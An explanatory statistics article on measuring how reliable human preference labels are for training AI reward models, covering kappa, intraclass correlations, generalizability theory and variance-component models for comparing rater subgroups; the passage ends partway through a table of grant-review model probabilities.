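# Subgroup Differences in the Reliability of Human Preference Labels

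## Preference labels, raters and the question of noise

Companies that build AI language models, the systems behind chatbots, pay people to judge what those models write. These people, called raters, read a prompt and one or two responses to it, then record which response is better, or how good or harmful a single response is. Each record is a preference label. Developers use large collections of labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number predicting how well people will like the response. They then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher numbers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

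Raters often disagree. Some disagreement comes from errors, such as misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong option when tired, and some reflects real differences of opinion. A subgroup is a set of raters who share a recorded characteristic, such as age band, gender, country or expertise. Both kinds of disagreement may be more common in some subgroups than in others. Whether anyone can show that one subgroup's labels are noisier than another's, and not just different, depends on what the labels record and how they are processed afterwards.

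### From a label to a reward

Developers ask people to judge responses because judging is easier than writing, and many people who could not write a good poem or legal summary can still say which of two is better. In the simplest format, raters choose between two responses to the same prompt, sometimes with the option of a tie. On an ordered scale, they also indicate how much better the preferred response is. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a course lecture by Lambert, contrasts a 5-point scale that has a tie in the middle with the 8-point scale used for early versions of the chatbot Claude, which has no midpoint, so raters must favour one response. Raters can also score a single response, for example from 1 to 5. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analyses scores of this kind on a 100-point scale.

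Most of this detail never reaches the reward model. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the comparisons to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response before training and stores any ratings separately. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from people in 75 countries. The prompt asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The rater preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The training record holds the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. Training then adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the recorded choices, which under the standard model depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards.

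The record does not identify the rater. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard model assumes all raters share one underlying preference mechanism, so it makes no difference who chose. When several people judge the same pair, their separate votes tend to be lost even earlier, because preference datasets routinely collapse several labels into one, as Xu, T.y.s.s and Plank observe in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. The usual method is a majority vote. Earlier research found that this can under-represent some sociodemographic groups, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) applies that finding to RLHF. A dataset in this form cannot be used to study subgroups of raters, however large it is.

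### How far experts agree

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept each rater's vote separate until they had measured agreement. They studied long reports that AI systems write after searching the web. For each of 5,651 research questions, three experts independently chose which of two such reports they preferred. The experts came from a pool of sixteen, all with at least a master's degree, and could not declare a tie.

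The set-up mostly favoured agreement. Before starting, each expert had to match the researchers' answers on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs. When criteria conflicted, the guidelines gave priority to whether the report answered the question, then to usefulness, completeness and coherence. The suggested time was 10 to 15 minutes per pair, and the researchers flagged any pair that an expert finished in under three. They also reviewed batches with low agreement, which may have slightly inflated the final agreement figures. However, they had removed weak reports beforehand, which made agreement harder because each comparison was between two fairly good reports.

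Two experts who judged the same pair of reports picked the same one only 71.4% of the time, and all three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs.

Raw agreement of this sort overstates reliability, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Chance-corrected measures subtract that luck. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the common form, known as kappa:

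$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the raters use each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to more. In the expert study, the software shuffled which report appeared as "Report 1", so each answer should come up about half the time and $P_e$ is close to 0.5. That gives (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.428, the Fleiss' kappa that Lv and colleagues report, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.412 to 0.444.

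Agreement also varied by topic. It was higher for law and regulation (kappa = 0.503) and science and technology (0.476), where a reader can check many of the claims, than for daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348).

On a widely used scale, 0.428 counts as "moderate", though James notes that the scale's thresholds are not universally accepted. Kappa also depends on how evenly the labels divide, which is a more serious problem for comparing subgroups. If raters in one group call 90% of responses safe and agree with each other 86% of the time, their kappa is only 0.22, because chance alone would produce 82% agreement. A second group that splits its labels evenly and agrees 75% of the time would have a kappa of 0.5. The second group has the higher kappa despite its lower raw agreement, and neither measure establishes which group took more care.

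Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound on how well any model could predict these labels; their best model reached 65.68%. James relays a warning against using agreement as a hard ceiling, and simple arithmetic supports it. The model is predicting the majority vote of three experts, not the vote of one. Suppose that on every pair about 83% of experts would favour the same report. Two experts would then agree 71.4% of the time, but a model that always picked the more popular report would match the majority vote about 92% of the time. The ceiling falls to 71.4% only if all the disagreement comes from pairs on which experts are evenly split.

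That 83% could arise in two ways. The experts might all have the same preferences but each make an error on about one pair in six, or they might make no errors, with about one expert in six holding a settled contrary view on any given pair. The raw agreement and the kappa are the same in both cases. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) makes the general point that an overall agreement score does not show whether low agreement comes from rater errors, the subjectivity of the task or vague guidelines.

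### Three ways two groups can differ

An everyday case helps here. A canteen asks its older and younger diners to score six soups from 0 to 100.

Two groups of diners can score soups differently without one group being noisier than the other. The older diners might be more generous and give every soup about ten points more, while both groups rank the soups in the same order. Or the older diners might like the mild soups and the younger ones the spicy soups. If everyone would give the same scores again next week, both groups are perfectly reliable. The younger diners would be noisier if they liked the same soups as the older ones but scored in a rush, so that one of them gave the lentil soup 80 on Monday and 55 on Thursday.

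The rating format affects how visible each difference is. A two-way choice hides generosity completely, because adding ten points to both soups does not change which one wins. On the 100-point scale, the same ten points lower any agreement measure that compares actual scores across the groups. A split between preferences for mild and spicy soup lowers agreement between the groups but may not affect agreement within each group, whereas rushing lowers both.

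Low agreement inside a group can come from varied tastes as well as from rushing. The younger diners might include chilli lovers, vegetarians and people who cannot stand coriander, all with firm opinions, and on a single day's scores they could look just like a careless group. The same goes for preference labels. If raters from one country agree with each other less than raters from another, they may be less consistent, or they may be a more varied set of people.

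*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical framework that separates what a rater believes about an item from how consistently the rater expresses that belief. In its examples, two people each label remarks as offensive or not, twice. One calls "You're being ridiculous" offensive both times and the other calls it inoffensive both times, so they apply different standards and there is no noise. For "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard", they share a standard, but one of them answers "offensive" the first time and "not offensive" the second. With only one round of labels, the two cases would look the same.

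Repeat labelling suggests that raters often contradict their own earlier labels. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowd workers label 50 texts in each of four language tasks, including judgements of offensiveness and sentiment, and then label them again two weeks later. On average, workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, which is not much more often than different workers agreed with each other (66.7%). A single round of labels would not have revealed this inconsistency. However, the sample was small, the researchers deliberately picked texts on which earlier raters had disagreed, and none of the tasks involved choosing between AI responses.

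Repeated labels show how inconsistent a rater is but not why. Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped to identify the cause by combining self-consistency with agreement between raters. Low agreement with high self-consistency would point to subjectivity, and low values on both would point to ambiguity or poor work. But when two specialists in their experiment classified the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, the classifications had no significant relation to the agreement figures. The specialists' agreement with each other also varied, with kappa ranging from 0.02 to 0.47. Consistent labels may also fail to reflect a rater's own views. Chew and colleagues describe a rater who considers sarcasm offensive but regularly fails to notice it, and who would therefore give the same mistaken answer twice.

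### Why the difference matters

If disagreement is noise, better task design can reduce it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends clear instructions, practice rounds and tasks short enough not to tire people out. More labels also help, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. In the example above, where each expert is wrong on one pair in six, a majority of three is right about 92% of the time.

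More raters and stricter instructions don't settle a real disagreement. Asking a hundred more diners about the spicy soup gives a more exact count of who likes it, but the diners remain divided. Stricter instructions can even make the labels worse. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a project that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. It pushed so hard for agreement that *America's Funniest Home Videos* landed in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The raters agreed on something that few viewers would recognise as violence.

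When raters really disagree, someone has to decide whose preferences the model should follow, and collecting more data won't settle that. Liu and colleagues list some candidates: an average over everyone, a separate target for each subgroup, a personal one for each user, or a compromise designed to hold up across all of them. Some cases fall between noise and real disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both raters can be entirely consistent. The problem is the ambiguous question, so it makes sense to rewrite it before discounting a rater or building a personal model for one.

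A developer who mistakes a minority's settled preferences for noise, and gives that group's labels less weight, will train a model that doesn't reflect the group's preferences because they differ from everyone else's. The opposite mistake may lead a developer to build a separate reward model for a subgroup and fit it to random variation in the labels.

Reliability statistics, which divide the spread in ratings among its sources, can convincingly show that members of one subgroup answer less consistently than members of another only if both groups judge the same items and the analysis allows for one group scoring higher and for the groups preferring different responses. A lower kappa or a wider spread of scores in one group is not enough. At least some raters must also judge the same items twice, since otherwise differences in taste among raters can be mistaken for carelessness. The confidence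 interval for the estimated difference should exclude zero. A claim that two groups are equally consistent needs an interval narrow enough to rule out a difference large enough to matter in training.

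## Dividing rating variance into its sources

When many people score many responses from 0 to 100, the scores vary for several reasons. Some responses are better than others, some raters are more generous, and some people misread the question. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is a convenient measure of this spread because the variances of independent sources add up to the total. The part that comes from one source is a variance component. An item is the thing rated, in this section usually a prompt with one response. Most reliability statistics compare the component due to differences between items with the rest of the variance.

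### Items, raters and what remains

In the simplest case, different people rate each item. The model for the $j$-th score of item $i$ is

$$X_{ij} = \mu + a_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all items. The term $a_i$ is how far above or below that average item $i$ would come if a great many people rated it, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever else went into this one score. Two scores for the same item have $a_i$ in common and nothing else, so their covariance equals the item variance, $\sigma^2_i$. Dividing it by the total variance gives a correlation, the intraclass correlation (ICC):

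$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_e}$$

The ICC is therefore the share of rating variance that is due to items, and also the correlation to expect between two raters' scores.

The error term in this one-way model covers a lot. If a response with a long-run average of 65 receives an 80, the rater may be generous, may like that sort of response or may have hit the wrong key. When the same raters score every item, which statisticians call a crossed design, each rater's own average shows how generous that rater is, and the model gains a term $b_r$ for it:

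$$X_{ir} = \mu + a_i + b_r + e_{ir}$$

Suppose ratings on a 100-point scale have an item variance of 200, a rater variance of 100 and a residual variance of 300, for a total of 600. The standard deviations are then about 14 points for items, 10 for raters' averages and 17 for the scatter that remains after accounting for both.

Whether the rater variance counts as error depends on how the scores are used. Absolute agreement requires raters to give the same number, so differences in their generosity count as error and the ICC is 200/600 = 0.33. Consistency requires only that raters place the items in the same order with the same gaps. A rater who adds ten points to every score doesn't affect consistency, so the rater variance drops out and the ICC is 200/(200 + 300) = 0.40. A developer who trains a model directly on scores pooled from many people needs absolute agreement. A developer who first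 converts each person's scores into choices between pairs of responses needs only consistency, because the rater's generosity cancels within each pair.

The same distinction applies when one subgroup gives higher ratings than another. If half the raters are older and score everything ten points higher than the younger half, the rater variance rises by 25. Absolute agreement across the whole pool falls slightly, to 200/625 = 0.32, while consistency stays at 0.40.

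Averaging ratings from several raters divides the error variance by the number of raters. With five raters, absolute agreement rises to 200/(200 + 400/5) = 0.71 and consistency to 200/(200 + 300/5) = 0.77.

### The forms of the intraclass correlation

These choices produce a family of coefficients that go by several names. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, set out six forms and labelled each with two numbers, the first for the design and the second for the number of ratings averaged. McGraw and Wong (1996), in *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients*, instead used A for absolute agreement and C for consistency.

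| Design and standard | Shrout and Fleiss | McGraw and Wong | One rating | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different raters for each item | ICC(1,1), ICC(1,k) | ICC(1), ICC(k) | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Same raters for all items, absolute agreement | ICC(2,1), ICC(2,k) | ICC(A,1), ICC(A,k) | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Same raters for all items, consistency | ICC(3,1), ICC(3,k) | ICC(C,1), ICC(C,k) | 0.40 | 0.77 |

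Shrout and Fleiss tied absolute agreement to raters drawn at random from a larger pool, and consistency to a fixed set of raters. McGraw and Wong separated the choice between agreement and consistency from the assumption about how raters were chosen, so an analyst can also report consistency for randomly drawn raters. When every item has its own raters, an analyst cannot estimate consistency, because a rater's generosity cannot be separated from the rest of the error.

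The ICC for these scores ranges from 0.33 to 0.77 depending on its form, so a reported ICC is ambiguous if the paper doesn't name the form. Two subgroups' ICCs are comparable only if the analyst used the same form and the same number of ratings for both.

### Reliable averages of unreliable labels

The gap in consistency between a single rating and the mean widens as more ratings are averaged. In the example, the mean across fifty raters has a consistency of 0.97, while that of a single rating remains 0.40.

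*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of where to put an advertisement in a chatbot's answer, shows how easily a reader can confuse the two. For each of 258 conversations, the researchers made four versions of the answer, with the same advertisement at the front, early, late or at the end. People compared the versions two at a time, once with the advertisement marked as sponsored and once without the mark, and could declare a tie. This gave 1,548 comparisons in each condition. People answered six questions about each comparison, including which version they preferred overall.

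To test reliability, the researchers split the conversations into random halves and estimated from each half how strongly people preferred each of the four positions. They then correlated the two sets of estimates, adjusted the correlation for the smaller sample in each half, and repeated this 100 times. For overall preference, the reliability was 0.975 with the sponsorship mark and 0.966 without it.

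Those figures describe the four averages. Each position appears in 774 comparisons per condition. If its score behaved like a simple average of 774 independent labels, position would need to explain only about 4% of the variance in a single label for reliability to reach 0.97. The remaining variance could be noise, differences of taste or real differences between conversations.

The benchmark has no agreement figure for single labels because, judging by its counts, it appears to have kept only one label per question and comparison. The only hint of how reliable single labels are comes indirectly, from a small model trained on part of the labels. It correctly predicted 50.5% of the held-out labels with the sponsorship mark and 55.8% without it, more than any of the eight leading models the researchers tested. With three possible answers, these figures are well below what one would expect if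 single labels were as reliable as the averages, but the model's own limits may explain the gap. Ai and colleagues note that the split-half figures do not set a ceiling on human performance.

A subgroup's average preference can be stable even when its members contradict one another or themselves. But reward models usually learn from the individual labels rather than the average.

### The spread of the items

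The ICC also depends on how much the items differ. If the item variance in the example were 50 instead of 200 and the same raters behaved the same way, consistency for one rating would drop from 0.40 to 50/350 = 0.14.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured this effect using an AI model as the rater. The model checked answers to science questions against ten-point checklists, marking each point as present or absent. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. Zhu then computed KR-20, a reliability coefficient for yes-or-no scores that measures how consistently the ten checklist points rank the answers. KR-20 was 0.52 for both the model's verdicts, 4.7% of which were wrong, and the correct verdicts. In simulations that held the error rate at 4.7% and changed only how much the answers varied in quality, KR-20 ranged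 from 0.01 to 0.68.

A subgroup that rates a batch of very similar responses will have a low ICC even if its members rate carefully. Giving both groups the same items removes the most obvious cause, but the item variance can still differ between groups. For example, if members of one group have opposing tastes, their disagreements cancel out and bring the group's item averages closer together.

Comparing the residual variances directly avoids this problem but has another. Suppose the members of one group rate every item half as far from the scale's midpoint as they otherwise would. All their variance components fall to a quarter of their size, so the residual drops from 300 to 75, although nobody has become more consistent. The ICC stays the same. An analyst comparing groups should therefore look at the variance components as well as the ICC.

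### Adding occasions

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, extends the same arithmetic to any number of sources of variance. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a training module from the National Council on Measurement in Education, contrasts it with classical test theory, which combines all error into one term. Generalizability theory distinguishes the object of measurement from the facets, which are the measurement conditions that could have been different. The object is usually a student in educational testing, but for preference labels it is the item, and the natural facets are raters and occasions.

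If every rater scores every item on several occasions, the model is

$$X_{iro} = \mu + a_i + b_r + c_o + (ab)_{ir} + (ac)_{io} + (bc)_{ro} + e_{iro}$$

Each term after $\mu$ has its own variance component. A term with two letters is an interaction, an effect specific to one combination of the two factors. The last column of the table shows where each component ends up if all raters score the items once, in the same session.

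| Component | What produces it | Where it goes with one round |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Some responses are better | Item |
| Rater | Some people are more generous | Rater |
| Occasion | Everyone scores higher on one day | Overall mean |
| Item by rater | A rater's lasting taste for a particular response | Residual |
| Item by occasion | One response looks better to everyone on one day | Item |
| Rater by occasion | One rater is in a generous mood on one day | Rater |
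| Item by rater by occasion, with all other error | A misreading, a slip or a change of mind | Residual |

NCME calls this merging "the problem of one", a phrase from the statistician Robert Brennan. When a facet has only one condition, nobody can estimate its variance, and reliability figures that leave it out are biased. For example, if a news story makes one response look bad to every rater on the day of the rating, that effect counts as a real difference between items and raises the ICC.

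Most important for comparing subgroups is the merging of taste and inconsistency in the residual.

### Two groups with the same intraclass correlation

Two hypothetical groups of raters each have the item variance of 200, rater variance of 100 and residual variance of 300 from the example. In the opinionated group, 200 of the residual is stable taste and 100 is occasion noise, the variation when the same rater judges the same item again. In the changeable group, 100 is taste and 200 is occasion noise. For simplicity, we assume that nothing else varies between occasions.

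Scores from one round contain three quantities that bear on the components. These are the variance of a single score, the covariance of two raters' scores for one item, and the covariance of one rater's scores for two items:

$$\text{Var}(X_{ir}) = \sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_r + (\sigma^2_{ir} + \sigma^2_e) = 600$$

$$\text{Cov}(X_{ir}, X_{ir'}) = \sigma^2_i = 200$$

$$\text{Cov}(X_{ir}, X_{i'r}) = \sigma^2_r = 100$$

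Scores by different raters for different items have no covariance. Taste, $\sigma^2_{ir}$, and occasion noise, $\sigma^2_e$, appear only as a sum, so both groups produce the same three numbers and the same value for every form of the ICC. If the effects follow normal distributions, the two groups' scores have the same distribution, and no estimation method could distinguish them, however many raters or items there are.

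A second round adds a fourth quantity, the covariance between a rater's two scores for the same item:

$$\text{Cov}(X_{ir1}, X_{ir2}) = \sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_r + \sigma^2_{ir}$$

The covariance between the two rounds is 500 in the opinionated group and 400 in the changeable one. Subtracting the item and rater variances from the covariance leaves the taste component, and subtracting the covariance from the total variance of 600 leaves the occasion noise. The correlation between the two rounds is 0.83 for the opinionated group and 0.67 for the changeable one. Half the average squared difference between a rater's first and second scores also estimates the occasion noise directly, as long as scores have not drifted up or down overall.

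Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, makes the same point about models answering test questions. With only one graded answer per model on each question, a model's weakness on a particular question can't be distinguished from an unlucky guess. In the chapter's simulation, the estimate of the interaction between model and question was badly inflated with one answer per pair and approached the true value only with repeated answers.

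Repeat ratings have to be fresh judgements, because a rater who remembers giving a 70 and enters it again will appear more consistent than they are. The gap between ratings also matters, because a rater's mood is more likely to be the same after ten minutes than after a month.

Clearer tasks, or asking each member to think again, could therefore remove up to two thirds of the residual in the changeable group but at most one third in the opinionated group.

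### From components to better designs

An analysis based on generalizability theory has two steps. A generalizability study, or G study, collects ratings under varied conditions and estimates the variance components. A decision study, or D study, uses those estimates to predict the reliability of untried designs.

Both steps use two kinds of error. Relative error, $\sigma^2(\delta)$, covers whatever can change the order of the items or the gaps between them. Absolute error, $\sigma^2(\Delta)$, adds everything that shifts the scores as a whole. Each has its own coefficient:

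$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2(\tau)}{\sigma^2(\tau) + \sigma^2(\delta)} \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2(\tau)}{\sigma^2(\tau) + \sigma^2(\Delta)}$$

The universe score $\tau$ is the average an item would get over every condition the analyst wants to generalize to. When raters are the only facet, the generalizability coefficient $E\rho^2$ is the consistency ICC, and the index of dependability $\Phi$ is the absolute-agreement ICC.

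For a design with $n_r$ raters who each score every item on $n_o$ occasions, the relative error is

$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{ir}}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{io}}{n_o} + \frac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n_r n_o}$$

Adding raters reduces the taste component, but having the same raters score everything again does not. In both imaginary groups, going from one rater to five raises $E\rho^2$ from 0.40 to 0.77. If one rater instead scores everything five times, $E\rho^2$ rises only to 0.48 in the opinionated group and 0.59 in the changeable one.

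NCME gives a fuller example, in which 100 students each write on four prompts and two raters mark all the essays. Student variance is 0.25. The largest source of error is the interaction of students with prompts, at 0.15, because students differ in which topics they write well on. With three prompts and two raters, $E\rho^2$ is 0.74. By the same formula, doubling the raters to four would raise it to about 0.78, while doubling the prompts to six would raise it to about 0.82.

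The module also shows that the coefficient rises slightly, to 0.76, if each prompt has its own pair of raters. Six raters then mark each student, and their individual leanings partly cancel. How raters are assigned can therefore change reliability even when the number of ratings stays the same.

### Which raters count

So far we have treated the raters as a sample from a larger pool, which makes raters a random facet. A facet is fixed if the analyst cares only about the conditions actually used, so any repeat of the study would use the same ones.

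Huebner, Skar and Huang, in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, discuss whether to treat a facet as fixed or random, using 419 texts by schoolchildren that two raters marked on eight scales, such as vocabulary and punctuation. The scales are a fixed facet if they cover everything that makes writing good, and a random one if another team could reasonably have chosen different scales. Designers of preference surveys face the same question when they ask about helpfulness, honesty and tone.

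Fixing a facet changes what counts as error. If the eight scales are treated as a sample, a student's particular strength on one of them counts as error. Fixing the scales makes that strength part of what the score is meant to measure, so its variance moves from the error to the universe score, and reliability goes up.

Treating the writing prompt as random rather than fixed can greatly lower the estimated reliability. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had two examiners mark essays by 30 students of Chinese. With the prompt fixed, the reliability of a single examiner's mark was 0.75 for stories and 0.85 for email replies. With prompts as a random facet, the same data gave 0.57 and 0.54. They point out that the usual correlation between two markers corresponds to the fixed version, but most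 users of the scores want to generalize beyond one prompt.

Treating the raters as fixed also moves taste variance from error into the universe score. For five particular members of the opinionated group, the universe score is the average of their settled views, with a variance of 200 + 200/5 = 240. Only occasion noise remains as error, so $E\rho^2$ is 240/260 = 0.92. For five particular members of the changeable group, it is 220/260 = 0.85. Computing these values requires the same raters to rate the same items more than once. The standard consistency formula gives 0.77 for both groups.

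Treating raters as fixed suits a company that wants to know what its own panel of experts thinks. A claim about older people, or about raters from one country, also covers people who were not in the study, so raters should be treated as random. The estimate then depends on how many members of the group took part as well as how many labels they produced.

### Estimating the components

The classical method uses three mean squares. One measures how widely the item averages spread around the overall average, one does the same for the rater averages, and one measures the scatter left after allowing for both. For a complete table of $n_i$ items by $n_r$ raters with one score in each cell, theory gives their expected values:

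$$E(MS_i) = \sigma^2_{res} + n_r\sigma^2_i \qquad E(MS_r) = \sigma^2_{res} + n_i\sigma^2_r \qquad E(MS_{res}) = \sigma^2_{res}$$

With 50 items and five raters, the example's variance components give expected mean squares of 1,300 for items, 5,300 for raters and 300 for the residual. An analyst works backwards, estimating the components from the observed mean squares. Using the values above, the item variance is (1,300 − 300)/5 = 200, and the rater variance is (5,300 − 300)/50 = 100.

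Each estimate is a difference, so it can be negative even though a true variance cannot. If raters barely differ in generosity, their mean square might be 280 by chance, which gives a rater variance of (280 − 300)/50 = −0.4. NCME attributes the problem to sampling variability, which a larger sample may fix, and notes that analysts often set such estimates to zero. Doing so is harmless in a single large study, but it raises the average estimate. When subgroups are compared, the smaller group will have more estimates near or below zero, so setting negative estimates to zero can bias the two groups' results by different amounts.

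Most current work uses restricted maximum likelihood (REML). Ordinary maximum likelihood finds the variances that make the observed scores most probable, but it tends to underestimate them because it treats estimated averages as known. REML corrects for this. The `lmer` function in the statistical language R uses REML by default and does not return negative variances. NCME reports that the methods usually agree closely unless negative estimates are involved.

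When raters score the same items more than once, the `lmer` formula in R is `score ~ 1 + (1|item) + (1|rater) + (1|item:rater)`, where the last term is the taste component. If every rater has scored each item only once, `lmer` stops with an error by default, because the data can't separate that term from the residual.

Raters in preference datasets rarely score every item, because no one has time to rate thousands. The simple mean-square formulas don't hold when scores are missing, but REML works with whatever scores exist, provided the raters' items overlap. If one team of raters scores the first half of the items and another scores the rest, a difference between the halves could come from the items or from the teams. Having both teams score some of the same items removes the ambiguity. Whether a score is missing must also be unrelated to what the score would have been. If people in one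 group skip the items they find hardest to judge, that group will seem more consistent than it is.

These models also give every rater the same residual variance. An analyst can instead fit each subgroup separately or use a model in which the variances depend on group membership.

### What the method shows about AI judges

Companies increasingly use AI models to score other models' output, and much recent work on generalizability theory concerns these AI judges. Asking a model to score something again costs very little, so researchers can afford the repeated ratings that human studies usually lack.

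*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied the method to a safety test. Three AI judges decided whether each of 141 responses was safe, with several wordings of the instructions and repeated runs. Messing treated responses and wordings as random but judges as fixed, because people choose judge models deliberately. Differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and judges' disagreement about particular responses added 16.7%. Repeated runs contributed less than 0.5%.

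In the decision study based on these figures, three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error of the average by 49% compared with the usual one judge and one wording, at nine times the cost. Five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the usual cost. Repeats accounted for so little of the variance partly because the average covers many items. On single items, variation between repeats was one of the large components, and it differed more than thirtyfold across types of hazard.

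The same arithmetic explains a result in *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026). Five AI models answered the 80 questions of a conversation test and also judged one another's answers. In a single score, differences between questions contributed more variance than differences in judges' severity for three of the five models, and slightly less for the other two. But when one judge's scores were averaged over all 80 questions, differences in judges' severity accounted for more than 94% of the variance, because averaging divides the question variance by 80 and leaves the judge variance unchanged. Rotating the five judges evenly through the questions cancels these differences without requiring more ratings, and it cut the variance by 27% to 40% compared with picking a judge at random each time. Rotation cannot remove a bias that all five judges share.

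Agreement does not guarantee accuracy in any of these studies. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) points out that variance components measure only the spread of the verdicts. Whether a majority vote is right also depends on how often the verdicts tie and which answer they tend to favour.

Song and colleagues come closest to comparing rater groups, because they estimated the variance components separately for the two human examiners and for seven AI models that marked the same 120 essays. The examiners differed more in severity, with a rater variance of about 0.09 for both stories and emails, compared with 0.04 for stories and zero for emails among the models. But the models had a far larger residual, 0.31 for stories and 0.40 for emails, compared with 0.07 and 0.09 for the examiners. With two tasks of each kind and two raters, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for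 the examiners and 0.71 for the models.

The analysis cannot show whether the AI raters were noisier, because it used only one score per rater and essay. The seven raters were different models, all now old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The residual could reflect steady differences in how each model read the marking rules, or changes in a model's marks from one run to the next. The human figures are also uncertain, because their rater variance is estimated from a single difference between two examiners.

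## Models in which the variances differ between groups

The simplest comparison of two subgroups, computing an ICC for each on the same items, can mislead because the ICC also depends on how much the items differ, as the previous section showed. Suppose the residual variance is 300 in both groups, but the item variance is 200 in the first and 100 in the second. For a single rating, consistency is 200/500 = 0.40 in the first group and 100/400 = 0.25 in the second. The ICCs alone would make the second group look less reliable, although its members' ratings scatter just as much as the first group's.

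Two groups can also have the same ICC when their noise levels differ. A third group with an item variance of 300 and a residual variance of 450 would have an ICC of 0.40, the same as the first group, although its residual variance would be 50% higher.

Analyzing each group separately becomes awkward when raters differ in age, gender and country at once, because each combination contains few people. The alternative is to fit one model to all the ratings and let the variances depend on group membership. Statisticians call this a heterogeneous variance components model.

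### A regression for each variance

Martinková, Bartoš and Brabec (2022), in *Assessing Inter-Rater Reliability with Heterogeneous Variance Components Models*, developed a general version and tried it on reviews of grant proposals. Several reviewers score each proposal, so a proposal plays the part that an AI response plays in preference data. The $j$-th score of proposal $i$ is

$$X_{ij} = \mu_i + a_i + e_{ij}, \qquad a_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2_{a,i}), \qquad e_{ij} \sim N(0, \sigma^2_{e,i})$$

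This is the one-way model from the previous section with one change. The mean, the item variance $\sigma^2_{a,i}$ and the residual variance $\sigma^2_{e,i}$ can now all depend on what sort of proposal it is. Each has its own regression:

$$\mu_i = \alpha_\mu + \beta_\mu^\top x_i \qquad \sigma_{a,i} = \alpha_a\, e^{\beta_a^\top v_i} \qquad \sigma_{e,i} = \alpha_e\, e^{\beta_e^\top u_i}$$

The vectors $x_i$, $v_i$ and $u_i$ hold recorded characteristics, such as the applicant's gender, and need not all hold the same ones. The $\alpha$ terms are baselines and the $\beta$ terms are the effects of the characteristics. The exponential, known as a log link, keeps the standard deviations positive and turns each effect into a ratio. If the analyst codes two groups as −0.5 and 0.5, then $e^{\beta_e}$ is the second group's residual standard deviation divided by the first's. For example, a $\beta_e$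 of −0.25 gives a ratio of 0.78, so the second group has 39% less residual variance than the first.

The ICC then depends on the characteristics too:

$$\text{ICC}_i = \frac{\sigma^2_{a,i}}{\sigma^2_{a,i} + \sigma^2_{e,i}} = \frac{\alpha_a^2\, e^{2\beta_a^\top v_i}}{\alpha_a^2\, e^{2\beta_a^\top v_i} + \alpha_e^2\, e^{2\beta_e^\top u_i}}$$

With two groups, if $\beta_a$ and $\beta_e$ are equal, the ICC is the same in both, however much noisier one of them is.

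### Eight models for two groups

For two groups, the mean, the item variance and the residual variance can each be equal or different, which makes eight possible models. Martinková and colleagues fit all eight and compare them with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the observed data under one model divided by their probability under another. Each probability is an average over all the parameter values the model allows, weighted by how plausible the analyst considered them beforehand. A model with an extra parameter spreads its probability over more possible datasets, so the Bayes factor favors it only if the extra parameter improves the fit enough.

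By convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 moderate, between 10 and 100 strong, and above 100 very strong. Values below 1 are evidence for the other model. Unlike a non-significant test, a Bayes factor can therefore provide evidence that two groups do not differ.

The analyst first gives all eight models the same probability, then updates the probabilities using the data. The table shows the resulting probabilities for two sets of grant reviews, one from the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS) and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In both, the groups are proposals led by women and proposals led by men.

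| Model | What differs between the groups | AIBS | NIH |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Nothing | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| M2 | Residual variance | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| M3 | Item variance | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| M4 | Item and residual variance | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| M5 | Mean | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| M6 | Mean and residual variance | 0.03 | 0.30 |
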